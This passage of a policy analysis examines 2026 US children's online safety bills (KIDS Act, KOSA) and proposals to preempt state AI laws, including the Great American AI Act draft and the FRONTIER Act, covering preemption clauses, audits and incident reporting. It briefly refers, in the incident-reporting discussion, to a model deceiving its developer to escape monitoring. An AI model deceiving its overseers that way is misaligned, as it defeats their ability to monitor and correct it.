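Endless scrolling illustrates what critics thought the House bill was missing. Under Senate KOSA, a regulator could argue that a platform was careless to build the feature at all, because it foreseeably leads to compulsive use. Under the House bill, the platform would have to give minors a way to limit the feature, with the most protective setting on by default. If it did, the regulator would have much less reason to object. The House bill's separate requirement for "reasonable policies" does not cover compulsive use,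 depression or eating disorders.

Bilirakis told the House that his bill addressed eating disorders and self-harm. Neither is on the bill's list of harms, which consists of severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other age-restricted products, and financial harm from deceptive practices. The bill's default settings might still help some teenagers at risk of eating disorders or self-harm.

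Supporters gave two better answers. Pallone said the preemption clause was written to let states impose their own duty of care. Trahan, Obernolte's partner on the Great American AI Act draft, defended the bill's protections as "built to last, not ones written to be struck down in court".

Some children's advocates disagreed with the senators. Fifteen children's and medical groups endorsed the House bill, while Issue One's *VOTE NO on the KIDS Act* counted more than 90 organizations against it. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician who worked on House KOSA, voted for the package but said she would keep calling for a duty of care.

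Maria Cantwell raised a different objection, that the bill's preemption language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Pallone replied on the House floor that the clause was meant to let such cases continue, including those based on consumer protection law.

The text mostly supports Pallone. Families usually sue for negligence or defective design, and section 704 exempts tort and product liability law even where that law conflicts with the act. This makes section 704 stronger than the savings clause in *Geier*, which did not protect a lawsuit that conflicted with federal objectives. Cantwell has a stronger argument about suits by state attorneys general, who often rely on consumer protection law. The March bill exempted general consumer protection law by name,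 but the June bill does not, so a state would have to show that its claim did not conflict with the act or that it gave minors greater protection.

### Free speech and age checks

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, thinks even the House bill goes too far. Its legislative director, Carolyn Iodice, said the bill would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet". In her view, the government may pursue people who use a platform to cause harm but may not redesign the platform. NetChoice, a technology trade group, preferred the House bill to the Senate's but considered it unconstitutional.

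The bill has some protection against this. Officials could not enforce it based on viewpoint, and its provision on harms would not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have found that certain limits on design features do not restrict speech. Other provisions, such as those singling out particular content, could face the strictest constitutional test. The outcome would probably differ across the package.

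The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the "should have known" standard. Its analyst Joe Mullin argued that platforms could not safely trust the ages users gave them, and would turn to identity documents, facial scans or software that guesses age from activity. KOSA and COPPA 2.0 both state that they do not require age verification, but Mullin's concern was that companies would check ages anyway to avoid liability. The weaker standard in the March bill would have reduced the pressure to do so, but would also have made it easier for companies to avoid learning that their users were children.

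### In the Senate

After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate, where Cruz intended to hold a committee session on Senate KOSA and other children's bills. An industry source expected the session in July, but Cruz had not set a date by the end of June. Cantwell worried that he would add the KIDS Act to the agenda. Bernard (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the package was reportedly unlikely to succeed.

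On August 3, the Congressional Research Service said the KIDS Act was still awaiting Senate consideration and expected debate over the duty of care, preemption and the knowledge standard. The Senate had passed its own COPPA 2.0 but not this Congress's version of KOSA. The KIDS Act apparently had not passed the Senate by early December, and it will expire in January 2027 unless it does.

Meanwhile, Blackburn had been working with the White House on a package that would combine her version of KOSA with preemption of some state AI laws.

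## Obernolte's AI bill and the offers to trade preemption for children's safety laws

Blackburn's package was one of two main attempts in 2026 to preempt state AI laws. The other was the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with a Democrat. It left children's safety to other bills.

### How the draft came about

Obernolte's 2026 draft offers federal rules in place of the state laws it would block, unlike the 2025 moratorium, which he had supported. The draft took a long time partly because he wanted a Democratic partner. He spent months looking for one, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had pressed for more oversight of AI, finally agreed to join him. She wrote that she did so because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

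The White House had published its own framework for AI legislation, which also covered child protection, on March 20. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) describes it as part of a push to replace the patchwork of state AI laws with a more uniform federal approach. Guthrie, Scalise and House Speaker Mike Johnson endorsed it, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Obernolte wanted Congress to carry out the framework through several bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

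Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on June 4, joined by two more members of each party. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy can last only "if it's written by both parties". But the draft did not come from the committee, and Bullock noted that neither appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

### What AI companies would have to do

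Much of the 269-page draft concerns education, jobs and research. Its main safety duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage.

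Twice a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company was complying and whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, would license the auditors. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and help enforce the rules.

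Most of these duties come from state laws, especially California's SB 53, but the draft is weaker than state law in some respects. New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and their fines for repeat violations reach $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also left out a case that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

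Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, nevertheless thinks the federal rules could be considerably stronger in practice. Under SB 53, a company can comply by publishing a framework with very little in it, as he thinks Elon Musk's xAI has done. The draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these documents. Illinois requires outside audits, but the companies pay for them, and the state's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors. Bullock expects auditors there to compete for business by being lenient. Federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules could prevent that.

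He also found a serious gap in the draft, which did not clearly require a company to improve its precautions if an auditor concluded they were inadequate. Much would also depend on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally been skeptical about AI safety concerns.

### Section 121 and the four test laws

In exchange, section 121 would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would not affect laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws that also cover AI, or common law remedies such as product liability claims. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

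Section 121 would clearly displace SB 53, one of the four test laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". It uses "preempt" only for laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call pointed out that the bill does not make this distinction. States could not enforce either group of laws, although the first would get a federal replacement.

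New York's SAFE for Kids Act should survive because it restricts how platforms use data to run a feed and doesn't regulate how anyone builds a model. California's automated decision-making regulations are less certain to survive, and Bullock expects the draft to preempt some of them. But their main duties, to notify people and let them opt out, apply when a business uses the technology to make a decision, so they look like regulation of use, which section 121 doesn't preempt. Any rule about how a company trains such a system would be more likely to be preempted.

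SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, would probably survive too. An operator can program an app to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, without changing the underlying model. The law's required protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts is a slightly harder case. An operator might meet that requirement after deployment by detecting certain messages and showing a crisis hotline. But if retraining the model were the only reliable method, a developer could argue that the law regulates development.

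The same problem affects many chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks laws on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than laws that require changes to a model's training or testing before release. But a state law might not say whether a company must comply through training and testing or through how it offers the chatbot. Whether section 121 preempts that law could then depend on what engineers can do with a finished model, which may change during the three years.

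### How courts might read it

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock considers it narrower than "relates to" but thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice as well as what it says. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain meat. The ban did not regulate slaughterhouses by name, but it worked as a command to them. A state ban on selling models trained in a particular way could face the same objection, though the comparison is inexact because the meat statute's preemption clause was broader than section 121.

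On this reading, section 121 could preempt more than its sponsors say. Texas, for example, prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office says the draft would preserve state laws on such material because they apply generally. A general ban on possessing it would qualify, but the Texas provision might not, because it specifically concerns AI development.

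Just Security, a law and policy website, has warned that courts might interpret AI preemption proposals' exceptions for "generally applicable" laws in ways that Congress does not expect. The phrase resembles one from constitutional law, where it serves a different purpose.

If the sponsors meant to preempt only the three state laws on frontier safety, they could have said so. Bullock suggested that they do so, and predicted that most AI safety advocates and many children's groups would then drop their opposition.

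### Objections from both sides

Before the draft appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would make federal standards a maximum rather than a minimum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said state laws did far more for children and consumers. House Democrats' own AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". State lawmakers feared losing their power to regulate AI, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

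The sponsors replied that states would keep most of their authority. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That is largely true of laws on finished products. But the draft has no children's safety rules, so if a court struck down a state's chatbot law under section 121, nothing in the draft would replace it.

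Carson's objection is strongest for laws that states have not written yet. Bullock thinks section 121 would matter most by blocking new state laws on AI development in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see. Trahan's office presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to stay involved. CAISI's powers would also end after three years, so Congress would have to act again to keep much of the federal oversight. Bullock worries that Congress passes AI laws so rarely that the 2026 rules might last long after they had become inadequate.

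Others thought the draft would burden companies too much. The trade group NetChoice supported the general effort but objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that it said could expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

The draft would also preempt less than the White House and Republican leaders appeared to want. According to Just Security, the White House's main targets were state laws that impose reporting duties on frontier developers and potential liability for catastrophic harm. Section 121 would displace the reporting duties but leave common law liability in place. The section would also do little for companies hoping to avoid state rules on chatbots or hiring software.

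These objections conflict because broader preemption would lose Democratic support, while narrower preemption would give Republicans less reason to accept new duties on companies. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that preempting state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### The FRONTIER Act

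Obernolte and Trahan had only published the June draft for comment, though some coverage described it as introduced. On July 23, they and the same four colleagues introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says they developed it as part of the broader Great American AI Act. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the first draft so that the group could develop a better bill.

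The new bill's preemption clause is much narrower. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems. It also preserves general laws, laws on AI use that put no duties on developers over how they build or release models, and rules for state governments' own AI.

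Of the four test laws, only SB 53 would be in danger. California could argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53, which took effect before the bill was written. That argument would conflict with the sponsors' stated purpose, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets. California's law on training data summaries, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

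The July bill would block fewer state laws than the June draft, but it drops the draft's three-year limit, so the preemption would last as long as the act remained in force.

The sponsors also changed the federal rules. The strictest audits would now apply only to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The definition of a critical safety incident now includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, but SB 53's should survive because the preemption clause does not cover that subject.

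The largest addition would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a later one up to 90, with renewals, and a developer could challenge the orders in court. In June, the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The bill would make the secretary's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

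### The White House offer

Six days after the June draft appeared, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the White House was negotiating a different bargain with key senators. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate AI. In return, Congress would pass KOSA, federal age verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI imitations of their voice and appearance. Blackburn was leading the effort to finish the text. Free speech groups objected.

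The White House had been moving toward such a trade since March, when its framework proposed both child protections and AI preemption. Blackburn's draft, released two days before the framework, combined the two in a single bill.

The June offer also addressed Blackburn's concern for musicians by adding the NO FAKES Act. That concern was one of her main reasons for opposing the 2025 moratorium.

The House passed the KIDS Act later that month, showing that a children's package could pass the chamber without AI preemption. That weakened the case for the trade, but Blackburn still had a reason to negotiate because the bill lacked the duty of care she wanted.

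### For and against a package

The best argument for combining the subjects is that AI preemption has failed without such a deal. Concern for children's safety laws helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, and many lawmakers who would never vote for preemption alone might accept it in exchange for KOSA. Even Bullock, who prefers to preempt state laws narrowly and one subject at a time, thinks it makes no political sense to override popular state laws on children's safety with a bill that offers nothing on the subject.

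A package could also settle how the preemption clauses fit together. The KIDS Act's exception for stricter state laws does not limit preemption in other bills. A package could protect a law such as SB 243 from every preemption clause, but only if negotiators included an exception that covered them all.

Opponents can answer that the children's bills do not need preemption to pass, since each chamber has passed a version of KOSA by a wide margin. Tying popular bills to AI preemption lets preemption's supporters block them unless preemption passes too. It also adds opposition from state officials, AI safety groups and others who do not object to the children's provisions. The House and Senate already disagree about the duty of care, and a package would give them more to disagree about.

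Children's advocates could also end up with a bad bargain. If the preemption clause resembled section 121, they would give up fairly little, since most of the state laws they care about regulate products after deployment. Under a clause like the 2025 moratorium, they could lose SB 243 and perhaps New York's limits on algorithmic feeds. In exchange they might get a version of KOSA without a duty of care. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar complaint about the March framework, telling Law360 that preemption was its "only tough and meaningfully binding provision".

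Obernolte's approach avoids much of this problem by trading federal rules on frontier AI for preemption of state laws on frontier AI. Each side can then compare the federal rules with the state laws they replace. But so narrow a bill does not offer relief from the much larger number of state laws on how people use AI, and that relief is what has made preemption attractive to many companies and Republicans.

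### After the election

None of these plans had reached a final vote by the autumn. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had come to the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September 9.

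In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027, so Guthrie will lose the chairmanship and the power to decide which bills the committee considers. Pallone, who negotiated the KIDS Act's narrow preemption clause, is his most likely successor. Broad preemption like that in the SECURE Data Act will be much harder to get through a committee Pallone leads.

A federal AI law is still possible after the election. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act may be the easiest of the AI preemption bills to revive, since it has three sponsors from each party and leaves state children's laws alone. Trump could still veto a bill if he thought it demanded too much of companies or preempted too little state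 law.

Republican leaders could try again to attach preemption to a year-end bill, as Scalise did in 2025, but they have little time. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
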